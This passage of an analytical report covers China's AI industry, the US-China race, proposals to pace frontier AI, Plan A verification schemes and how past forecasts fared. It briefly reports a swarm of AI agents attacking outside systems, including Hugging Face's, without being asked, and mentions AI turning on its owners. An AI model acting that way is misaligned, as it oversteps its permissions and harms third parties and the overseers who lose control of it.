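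Provincial investment and the publication of models also make Chinese AI development harder to stop. Beijing could order every company to halt training, and its crackdown on technology companies suggests that they would obey. But it would have to monitor many laboratories and overrule the provinces that have invested in them. Models already published would remain in use around the world despite the order.

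The industry is more vulnerable to problems that hit every company at once. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia capacity from data centres outside China and has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh, citing The Information. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the gap with American models could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. A fall in share prices would hurt both Z.AI and MiniMax, though Alibaba and ByteDance could keep going.

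Chinese AI is therefore unlikely to stop because a company fails, and much more likely to slow down as a whole for lack of chips. A long shortage could also leave only two or three developers able to train large models, with most of their chips coming from Huawei. Beijing would find them much easier to direct than the many developers it has now.

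## How China affects the pace of American AI and the chance of a slowdown

Competition with China gives American companies a reason to build AI faster and American officials a reason not to stop them. Some analysts think this effect matters more than anything Chinese developers achieve themselves. If they are right, forecasters need to know what Americans believe about Chinese AI as well as how good it is, because a mistaken fear that China is about to take the lead can speed up American AI as much as a justified one.

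Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues for this view. Its author also co-wrote an academic paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

### How China entered American policy

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. Since then, companies and officials have used China to argue for very different policies:

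| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | It had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Its companies would get ahead in areas such as facial recognition | Fewer restrictions |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Its plans and progress should worry all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI; tighter controls on chipmaking machines |
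| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | It would take the lead if California passed a safety bill | No compulsory safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over its authoritarian AI | Faster data-centre construction; looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Advanced chips could let it close the gap | Tighter chip controls |
| 2025 | David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser | Its AI should run on American chips | Looser chip controls |

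An American intelligence official who looked into Altman's claim concluded it was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The argument had some effect. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China partly because officials believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, and David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke it.

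The usual reply is that the rivalry is real, regardless of who profits from talking about it. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a congressional committee that America should win because AI systems reflect the societies that build them. Chhabra (2025), whom Transformer names as one of the officials behind the Biden controls, was working for Anthropic when he told the Senate that chips were the most important factor America could control. Anthropic accepted some cost for its position in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies.

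Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that America can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain which capabilities it would involve, how long it would last, or how a better model would turn into military power. This is a fair criticism. Chinese models are only months behind, so China is a serious competitor. But that doesn't show that its leaders are racing to AGI, and most of the evidence suggests they aren't. American policy responds to the race that Americans think they are in, so a forecaster has to account for that belief even if it is wrong.

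### Would American companies slow down without China?

American AI companies would still face pressure from one another and from investors if China stopped building AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that stopped work for three months would therefore probably be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one caught up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for customers and investors' money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

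Without China, though, the US government could more easily slow every American company at once. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They said that both companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A law could remove this pressure between American companies because it would bind all of them, but one of the main arguments against such a law is that it could not bind Chinese companies.

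The reactions to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), fit this account. Amodei called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, without being asked to. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Altman and Elon Musk supported him, as did DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, more cautiously, but the White House pushed back. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

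The executives risked little by offering their support, because some of the coordination Amodei wanted is legally difficult without the government's help. Even without a Chinese rival, the government might have refused, since AI brings investment and faster growth. Still, competition with China probably does more to prevent a law that would slow American AI than to make the companies work faster.

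### How long a lead allows a pause to last

Amodei argued in a September essay that unless China slows down too, democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese projects could pull ahead. That limit depends on how fast China would progress without new American models to learn from.

Suppose American models lead by *L* months and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American companies stop completely and China keeps its pace, China draws level after *L* months. If a share *s* of China's progress comes from new American models, China loses that share and needs *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months:

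| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that America is 4 to 8 months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if America paused. For both estimates to be right, between a third and two-thirds of Chinese progress would have to depend on new American work. The group counts both distillation and algorithms that Americans discover toward this share. In *Kimi K3*, Interconnects attributes at most a small part of that model's ability to distillation. If American algorithms also matter less than the group thinks, America could not pause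 for as long before China caught up.

The formula may also be too optimistic because it assumes that China stops benefiting from American models as soon as American companies stop improving them. Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale. Ho finds that copying mostly helps a company catch up and does much less to help it overtake. China might therefore reach the old American level at nearly its usual speed and slow down only after that. If America led by six months and half of China's progress depended on America, China would catch up 6 to 12 months after the halt.

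A pause could also last longer than the measured gap between American and Chinese AI. scaling01 points out that the gap is usually measured by looking back to when American companies were at China's current level, but the length of a pause depends on how long China will take to reach today's American level. If American companies made the last six months of progress at double speed because AI did much of the research, a Chinese developer working at the ordinary speed would need a year to make the same progress.

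American companies could also slow down without stopping. If they had a six-month lead and half of Chinese progress depended on America, they could work at half speed for two years before China caught up, because China would slow to three-quarters of its usual speed. American AI would then be a year behind where it would otherwise have been, the same delay as from a complete one-year halt. In this simple model, the lead and China's dependence on America determine the total delay available, however American companies spread it out.

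Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says it will take many years to make the risk very small, so America would need an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while their government negotiates. If China refused a deal, the companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

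The group's proposals for a slowdown in America alone would let companies earn money from existing models. One would require them to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

America could make more time for a pause by extending its lead over China. The Institute for Progress proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection against model theft. The AI Futures Project says American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they rushed to build a very powerful model, China might steal it almost at once. If American companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they could end up with a longer lead.

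However, the same measures may make China less willing to cooperate. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that America wants "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese researchers quoted in the article objected that he wanted China's help with a slowdown while trying to widen America's lead. A more serious danger, raised by Bauschard, is that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

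### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to move the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close his competitors were.

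The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods during the delay, so if the next model arrives six weeks late, it can benefit from six more weeks of research.

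The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The estimates below assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the time when AI is taking over AI research:

| Measure | Delay to AI that matches top human researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
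|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. If the American lead allows a total delay of about a year, the longer waiting period would use up 30 to 40 percent of that time. America could therefore adopt Amodei's proposal without an agreement with China and still expect to stay ahead. The six-week delay to pretraining uses up less than 1 percent, so Anthropic's competition with other American companies is a much better reason to call that delay substantial than its competition with China.

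Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a good argument against a long pause by America alone, but a weaker one against a pause of a few months, after which America would probably still be ahead by his own estimate of its lead.

### The plan for an agreement with China

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a 2029 deal between America and China that delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

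Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the deal would work:

1. Both governments control who gets new AI chips and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They use sales records and the visible size of data centres to find existing chips. The scenario's authors expect to find 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side can inspect, with equipment that shows what the chips are doing.
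4. From the early 2030s they let companies train better models, under a limit that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those AI systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

The paper expects China to agree because it would share America's fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The paper also argues that cheating would do little good. If China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, it would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level by itself. At the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of China's compute was about 42,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Huawei's Horinger campus has. The hidden stock would be larger by 2029, but everyone else would also have more compute.

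Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives another reason for America to agree in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He says advanced AI threatens the country that builds it in a way nuclear weapons don't, because it could turn on its owners or let a president become a dictator. Under the plan, companies would have to publish their AI research, which would make dangerous work easier to spot but also help China catch up.

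Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that terms good enough for one government would be unacceptable to the other. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be very reluctant to give. A deal that kept America's lead would look like containment to Beijing. Being able to check compliance through inspections doesn't give either country a reason to agree to a deal. Friedman also doubts that China's leaders would open their data centres even if they understood the risk, because they might prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

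The reactions to Amodei's September essay support Friedman's objection. The White House resisted slowing down, and China's commerce ministry saw the essay as a plan to hold China back. An enforced tie also appeals less to China's leaders if they aren't trying to win a race to AGI. But Friedman's argument depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. An American president who expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have much less reason to protect a lead in building one. An incident far worse than the Hugging Face attack could therefore lead both sides to accept a deal they would now refuse.

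The scenario doesn't treat its plan as likely either. According to Friedman, it gives the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and a deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, those figures imply a 2 to 8 percent chance of an agreement that works for a decade. In an interview, Kokotajlo gave slightly higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A or something like it.

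*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter approach, in which a coalition led by America and China would limit the size of training runs, ban dangerous research and halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe. China would not get the same chance to catch up at the frontier, but both countries would give up more of AI's benefits.

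### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in autumn 2026. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of a new dialogue on AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty from the September talks but urged both sides to discuss loss of control over AI and the speed of its development.

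They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres, and America tightened its controls on rented chips the same month.

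A hotline and a dialogue are close to what Friedman recommends instead of Plan A. He would start with small steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections, and add more as each succeeds. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

The equipment for monitoring data centres may not be ready before AI research is fully automated. Astral Codex Ten says it would take one to two years to develop, and Friedman notes that much of the necessary work has not started or is behind schedule. If serious work began in early 2027, the equipment would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029. In his July interview, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation was the end of 2028, and in November his group brought its forecast forward to 2027. Without the equipment,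 a joint pause would need much cruder methods. The AI Futures Project suggests that each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, which would be far more expensive but easier for the other side to check.

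## How analysts use knowledge of China in forecasts, and how the forecasts have done

Any forecast of an agreement between America and China, or of the gap between their AI models, depends partly on guesses about what Chinese officials and companies will do. Knowledge of China can improve those guesses.

The simplest method is to use a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. Only about a quarter of China's earlier guidance funds had reached their target size by 2021, so a forecaster might start with a one-in-four chance that the new national venture capital fund will reach its target, then raise that estimate somewhat because the central government backs the fund.

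National AI targets provide a much weaker base rate for forecasts because so few have come due. JPMorganChase lists three from China's 2017 plan: catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and leading the world by 2030. China missed the first, judging by how far its companies trailed when ChatGPT came out in 2022. DeepSeek R1 arguably met the second.

Knowledge of China can also make a forecast more cautious. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a government determined to pool the country's chips, but gave its national project only about half of China's AI compute in 2026. Other chips were being used for work such as recommending videos, or were spread across many small, distant clusters. Even some new chips went elsewhere, because companies had already placed large orders and did not want to give them all up. The scenario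 was less cautious about how quickly rival companies would cooperate, allowing them only about half a year to go from sharing ideas to sharing models and dividing up tasks.

An expert may instead suggest signs to watch. JPMorganChase ends each part of its assessment with a short watchlist and argues that changes in China's grid capacity or in American building permits will shape the race years before benchmarks show the effect. A sign is useful only if it is more likely in one future than in another. China will probably keep adding power stations whether or not it gets enough chips, so its output of high-bandwidth memory is a better sign for the next year or two.

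Finally, analysts can include a development in China as one possible turn of events in a scenario. In "Chinese Surprise", one of the futures in RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a major breakthrough after policymakers in the rich democracies have spent years playing down Chinese progress. A scenario like this helps a government prepare for an event without estimating how likely it is.

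### The sources and their faults

JPMorganChase points out that neither government, and none of the companies, has much reason to disclose its progress or its problems. Analysts therefore piece the picture together from sources that people produced for other purposes:

| Source | What it can show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Official plans and speeches | What officials will praise and try to fund | Vague terms, which translators render differently |
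| Procurement notices | What a public body wants to buy, and sometimes the price | No proof that the goods arrived or that anyone used them |
| Company filings | Revenue, spending and some technical details | Companies choose what to leave out, such as the names of chip suppliers |
| Chip teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and examine it | Who made the silicon and the memory | A few samples can't show how many chips exist or how well they work together |
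| State media in foreign languages | What Beijing wants foreigners to believe | The message for Chinese officials may be different |

Translation can change a forecast. Readers of an English version of the Five-Year Plan may expect a race to superintelligence if the translation uses "AGI", but better office software if it uses "general-purpose AI".

Chinese media for domestic readers have gaps too. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many Chinese articles about the scenario left out China and its fictional national champion and covered only the technical material. Others toned down the parts about Chinese espionage or AI systems betraying their makers. These articles would be a poor guide for an analyst judging how Chinese readers felt about a race with America, because editors had removed the race from the discussion.

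### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Huawei chips?

In May 2026 JPMorganChase described DeepSeek's V4 as "reportedly trained on Huawei's chips". If DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on those chips, export controls would matter much less than their supporters think. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, published in August by the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham (2026) compared the original statements with what the chips can do.

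DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei promised that customers could run V4 on its Ascend 950 systems, and a later Reuters story had DeepSeek using Ascend chips for part of the training. All of these claims are narrower than the bank's. A developer may optimise a model for a chip only so that customers can run it there, and "training" covers several stages. Pre-training uses the most compute, while fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data come later and use less.

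More evidence came from a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that the company had some 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Cunningham estimates that this many chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large version of V4, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the small one. Paying customers were using roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly serve those customers and do much of the later training, which consists largely of running the model and scoring its answers.

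Pre-training models on Huawei's chips is much harder than running them. Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models, but Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 trains them eight to ten times as fast as an Ascend chip. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's. At that rate, 16,000 chips would take five months, which is slow but possible. However, the 950DT was not due until late 2026, months after V4 came out. Cunningham concludes that the evidence does not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and adds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

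LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan, is a better example of pre-training on Chinese chips. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 of them. It didn't name the maker, but it said each chip had less memory than Nvidia's H800 (80 gigabytes). That rules out Huawei's 910C (128 gigabytes) and 950 series (at least 112). Cunningham infers that Meituan used Huawei's older 910B (64 gigabytes), or something similar, and that the final run took about 33 days.

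Nobody outside Meituan can check that the run went as smoothly as the company says, and Cunningham's 33-day figure depends on an efficiency that Huawei reported for a cluster of only 6,000 chips. LongCat also performs well below the best models. Still, Meituan's account is consistent with the known limits of the hardware.

Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model like Kimi K3. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is 5 to 9 percent of the 950s Huawei will make in 2026. A forecaster should therefore not assume that Chinese developers would stop producing large models if they lost all access to Nvidia chips. They would have to pay more, wait longer and design their models around Huawei's weaknesses. They would also have fewer chips for experiments, which matters because the final training run may take only a fifth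 or less of the compute used to develop a model.

### Scenarios, matrices and numerical questions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped the result many times until they had a story they found plausible. This method forces forecasters to make the details fit together. For example, they had China's compute doubling to 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, so they had to explain where the extra 1.5 million would come from. They attributed 450,000 to smuggled Nvidia chips, 800,000 to Huawei and 250,000 to legal imports.

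But readers tend to remember a scenario and forget that each added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only 17 percent.

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) used a matrix of assumptions instead. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, they ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Three questions with two answers each give eight possible worlds. In half of them superintelligence is achievable:

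| Catching up | China | Result | Suggested American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race | Consider a new Manhattan Project; enforce chip controls to the limit |
| Hard | Not racing | America alone at the top | Go slowly enough for safety work to keep up |
| Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads quickly | Race defensively and prepare for attacks |
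| Easy | Not racing | A short American lead | Use the lead to strengthen defences |

The matrix is good at exposing assumptions. People who want a Manhattan Project usually assume the conditions in the first row, but the evidence from 2026 fits the last row better, because Chinese developers follow within months and their government isn't making an all-out push. In that scenario, Sullivan and Feldman find the case for holding back somewhat more compelling, though they warn that China could race in secret.

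The essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It also treats some answers as fixed when they could change together. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if America reaches superintelligence without a rival, so the world in the last row might become the one above it just when the difference mattered most. They acknowledge that each answer is a matter of degree and suggest that policymakers think in probabilities.

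A numerical question leaves out the story and the strategy, but it has a clear result. In mid-2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance, with a range from 65 to 80, that a Chinese model would be as good as Claude Fable by March 2027, meaning a score of at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One common scoring rule squares the forecaster's error, so this forecast will receive a penalty of 0.07 if the answer is yes and 0.53 if it is no. Analysts can compare forecasters' penalties over many questions to judge whose probabilities to trust.

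A simple extrapolation gives some support to Sentinel's number. Epoch AI's data put the best Chinese score at about 145 at the end of 2025, so China needed 15 more points in 15 months, or about 12 a year. The best Chinese score rose by only 6 points between R1's release in January 2025 and the end of that year. But Epoch AI found that the world's best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and at that pace China would reach about 163. One of Sentinel's forecasters said that Chinese models would gain those 15 points if the trend continued, but that a chip shortage could break the trend.

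Even a precise question can mislead readers who take it for a broader one. In January 2024, 37 forecasters put the chance of a yes on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) at 81 percent. The question resolved as yes five weeks after it opened. Yet on Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The forecasters were right by the question's definition, but their success is little evidence of whether China will take the lead.

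### How AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* have done

AI 2027 is unusually easy to check, because it gives numbers and dates. These are its main claims about China in mid-2026:

| Claim in AI 2027 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China has 12% of the world's AI compute | About 10%, or 14% by a count that includes rented chips | Close |
| China has 3 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million at the end of 2025, a third of them in rented data centres abroad | Close, or too high if only chips inside China count |
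| Chinese-made chips are three years behind | About four years behind Nvidia | Slightly too favourable to China |
| The best Chinese developer is six months behind | Three to eight months for most models and tests | About right |
| The government begins to nationalise AI research | No sign of it | Wrong |
| Over 80% of new chips go to one site, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant | No known site of that kind | Wrong |

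The scenario was quite accurate about Chinese industry but wrong about Chinese politics. The size of the error is clearest at Tianwan, which ends up with 10 percent of the world's AI compute in the AI Futures Project's summary. By comparison, Huawei's Horinger campus has less than half a percent.

Chip production is easier to forecast than a decision to nationalise an industry, because it changes slowly and its inputs are visible in trade and company data. Such a decision may depend on a few people who don't explain themselves. The scenario attributed the decision to a general secretary who distrusted software companies but gave in to hawks in the Party. Data on chips could not have made this guess about his thinking reliable.

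The scenario could be early instead of wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the group's quantitative predictions for 2025 was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It did not grade the claims about China, which were not yet due. The scenario has Beijing beginning its national project in mid-2026, about 15 months after the scenario was published. At 65 percent of the pace, this would take 23 months, which moves the start to around March 2027. If there is still no sign of a project by summer 2027, slow technical progress will no longer be a good explanation.

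The same grading found that the scenario also overstated the top American company's lead over its main American rivals. The scenario put them three to nine months behind, but the real gap was zero to two months. The leader therefore has less room to slow down than the scenario assumed, whatever China does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected open models to fade as companies kept their best algorithms secret, which would give America a lasting advantage if it protected those secrets from spies. He also thought China could stay competitive by building power stations faster than America.

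China's lead in electricity has grown as he expected, although it can't yet make up for the shortage of chips. But open models have not faded. By yaroslavvb's measure, the best ones, most of them Chinese, trailed closed models by nearly ten months in December 2024 and by 2 to 3.5 months in the first half of 2026.

The very best models are still closed, but Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on more than that. He wanted America to guard its algorithms and models like state secrets so that rivals would have to do without them. Secrecy does little to deprive rivals who can download something similar a few months later. His case is no stronger if Chinese companies built their models through distillation, because an advantage that competitors can copy by opening customer accounts is not secure. Some of his other predictions, including a US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028, are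 not due yet.

### Did the gap close or widen in 2026?

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July prompted many claims that China had caught up. Axios reported that American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable until early 2027, and that Moonshot had reached the level of Mythos months earlier than expected. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

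Most of these reactions went too far. Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, the skill for which Mythos was best known. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 also solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models scored close to 90 percent. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so people who had followed the trend had little reason to be surprised.

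Several forecasts and judgements from 2026 are specific enough to check:

| Who and when | Forecast or judgement | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May | China is 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills | Six to seven months in October, so right at the low end |
| Elon Musk, June | A Chinese model of Fable 5's class by the first quarter of 2027 | Right on a broad index, with months to spare |
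| Tang Jie of Z.AI, June | Sooner than Musk expects | Right on the same index |
| Interconnects, July | The gap has shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 | Right for general ability, too low for specialised tests |
| Fedasiuk, July | China has caught up | Too strong, since the gap was about three months even on broad indexes |

Amodei's estimate was about hacking, while Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, succeeded mostly in other areas. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) nevertheless treated the release as having overtaken the estimate. AI Brief's *Z.ai says China can reach Fable 5-class models before 2027* (2026) reported the exchange between Musk and Tang. Tang was promoting his own company's models, but a competitor's model proved him right. By late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index that keeps a constant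 scale. Interconnects gave the most accurate estimate of the general gap, perhaps because it compared several indexes instead of using one ranking.

Those who said the gap had already closed often relied on a percentage that means little. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure came from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink the percentage without changing anything about the models. On the usual version of the scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

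A gap in points can also be hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months. The best American score must have risen faster or in bigger jumps in 2026, so China's lag could be holding steady in months even as it grows in points.

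Forecasters sometimes relax their own standards when they grade themselves. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake American developers on a major leaderboard. While the prediction was still open, the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) then counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's web development leaderboard, although by the earlier standard it was wrong, or at best partly right.

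The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 48 percent as hits. Of the six that mention China or Chinese companies, only two were hits, including the doubtful one about Kimi K3. One of the four misses, that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war by 2019, came true a few years later. Six predictions are far too few to show that China is harder to forecast than the rest of AI, but they suggest that forecasters often foresee the direction of events without getting the date right.

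### Specialists and generalists

These records don't show whether China specialists forecast better than generalists, because the two groups mostly answered different questions and few people attached probabilities to their answers. A fair test would give both groups the same dated questions, such as whether Beijing will allow a given chip import by June, and compare their average error scores.

The available cases are mixed on whether knowledge of China improves forecasts. Singer and Sheehan, who specialise in Chinese AI policy, expected China to keep supporting AI companies while gradually tightening its rules. This describes 2026 much better than the sudden nationalisation in AI 2027. But users of the Manifold prediction market, who are mostly not China experts, also thought nationalisation unlikely. AI 2027 was written by generalists, and its compute forecasts did well. Specialist knowledge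 may help most in predicting what the Chinese government will do and least in predicting how good the next model will be, but that is a guess from a handful of cases.

### A worked forecast for the end of 2027

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many months the best released Chinese model will trail the best released American one on a broad index at the end of 2027. American policy on chips and distillation could take three main directions, and the probabilities below are illustrative:

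| Policy | Probability (illustrative) | Expected gap | Chance of a gap over six months (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: Washington enforces the rule on rented chips, and American companies stop most distillation | 30% | 9 months | 80% |
| Mixed: Washington grants some licences and enforces its rules unevenly, or Beijing turns down the chips it offers | 50% | 5 months | 30% |
| Loose: Washington allows large chip sales, and Beijing lets companies buy | 20% | 2 months | 5% |
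| Weighted total | 100% | 5.6 months | 40% |

The expected gaps start from Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026. Nine months is a fairly cautious figure for the tight policy, because losing all rented chips would add about four months by the compute formula, and DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could reach nine months if distillation became impossible. Under the loose policy, the table's expected gap is two months. Doubling China's compute would be worth about seven months, enough to put China ahead, but copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake. Two months would still be smaller than any gap on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and 2025, when the range was 4 to 14 months.

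Knowledge of China matters most for the 20 percent probability of the loose policy, which combines a 40 percent chance that Washington will allow large chip sales with an even chance that Beijing will then let companies buy. An analyst certain that Beijing would accept would double the probability to 40 percent, but its cool response to the H200 might be reason to halve it to 10 percent.

The result is not very sensitive to these choices. The expected gap rises to 6.7 months with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and falls to 4.2 months with 10, 50 and 40 percent. Switching from a broad index to specialised tests adds about three months, more than the 2.5-month difference between those two estimates. Forecasters should therefore choose a measure before debating policy.

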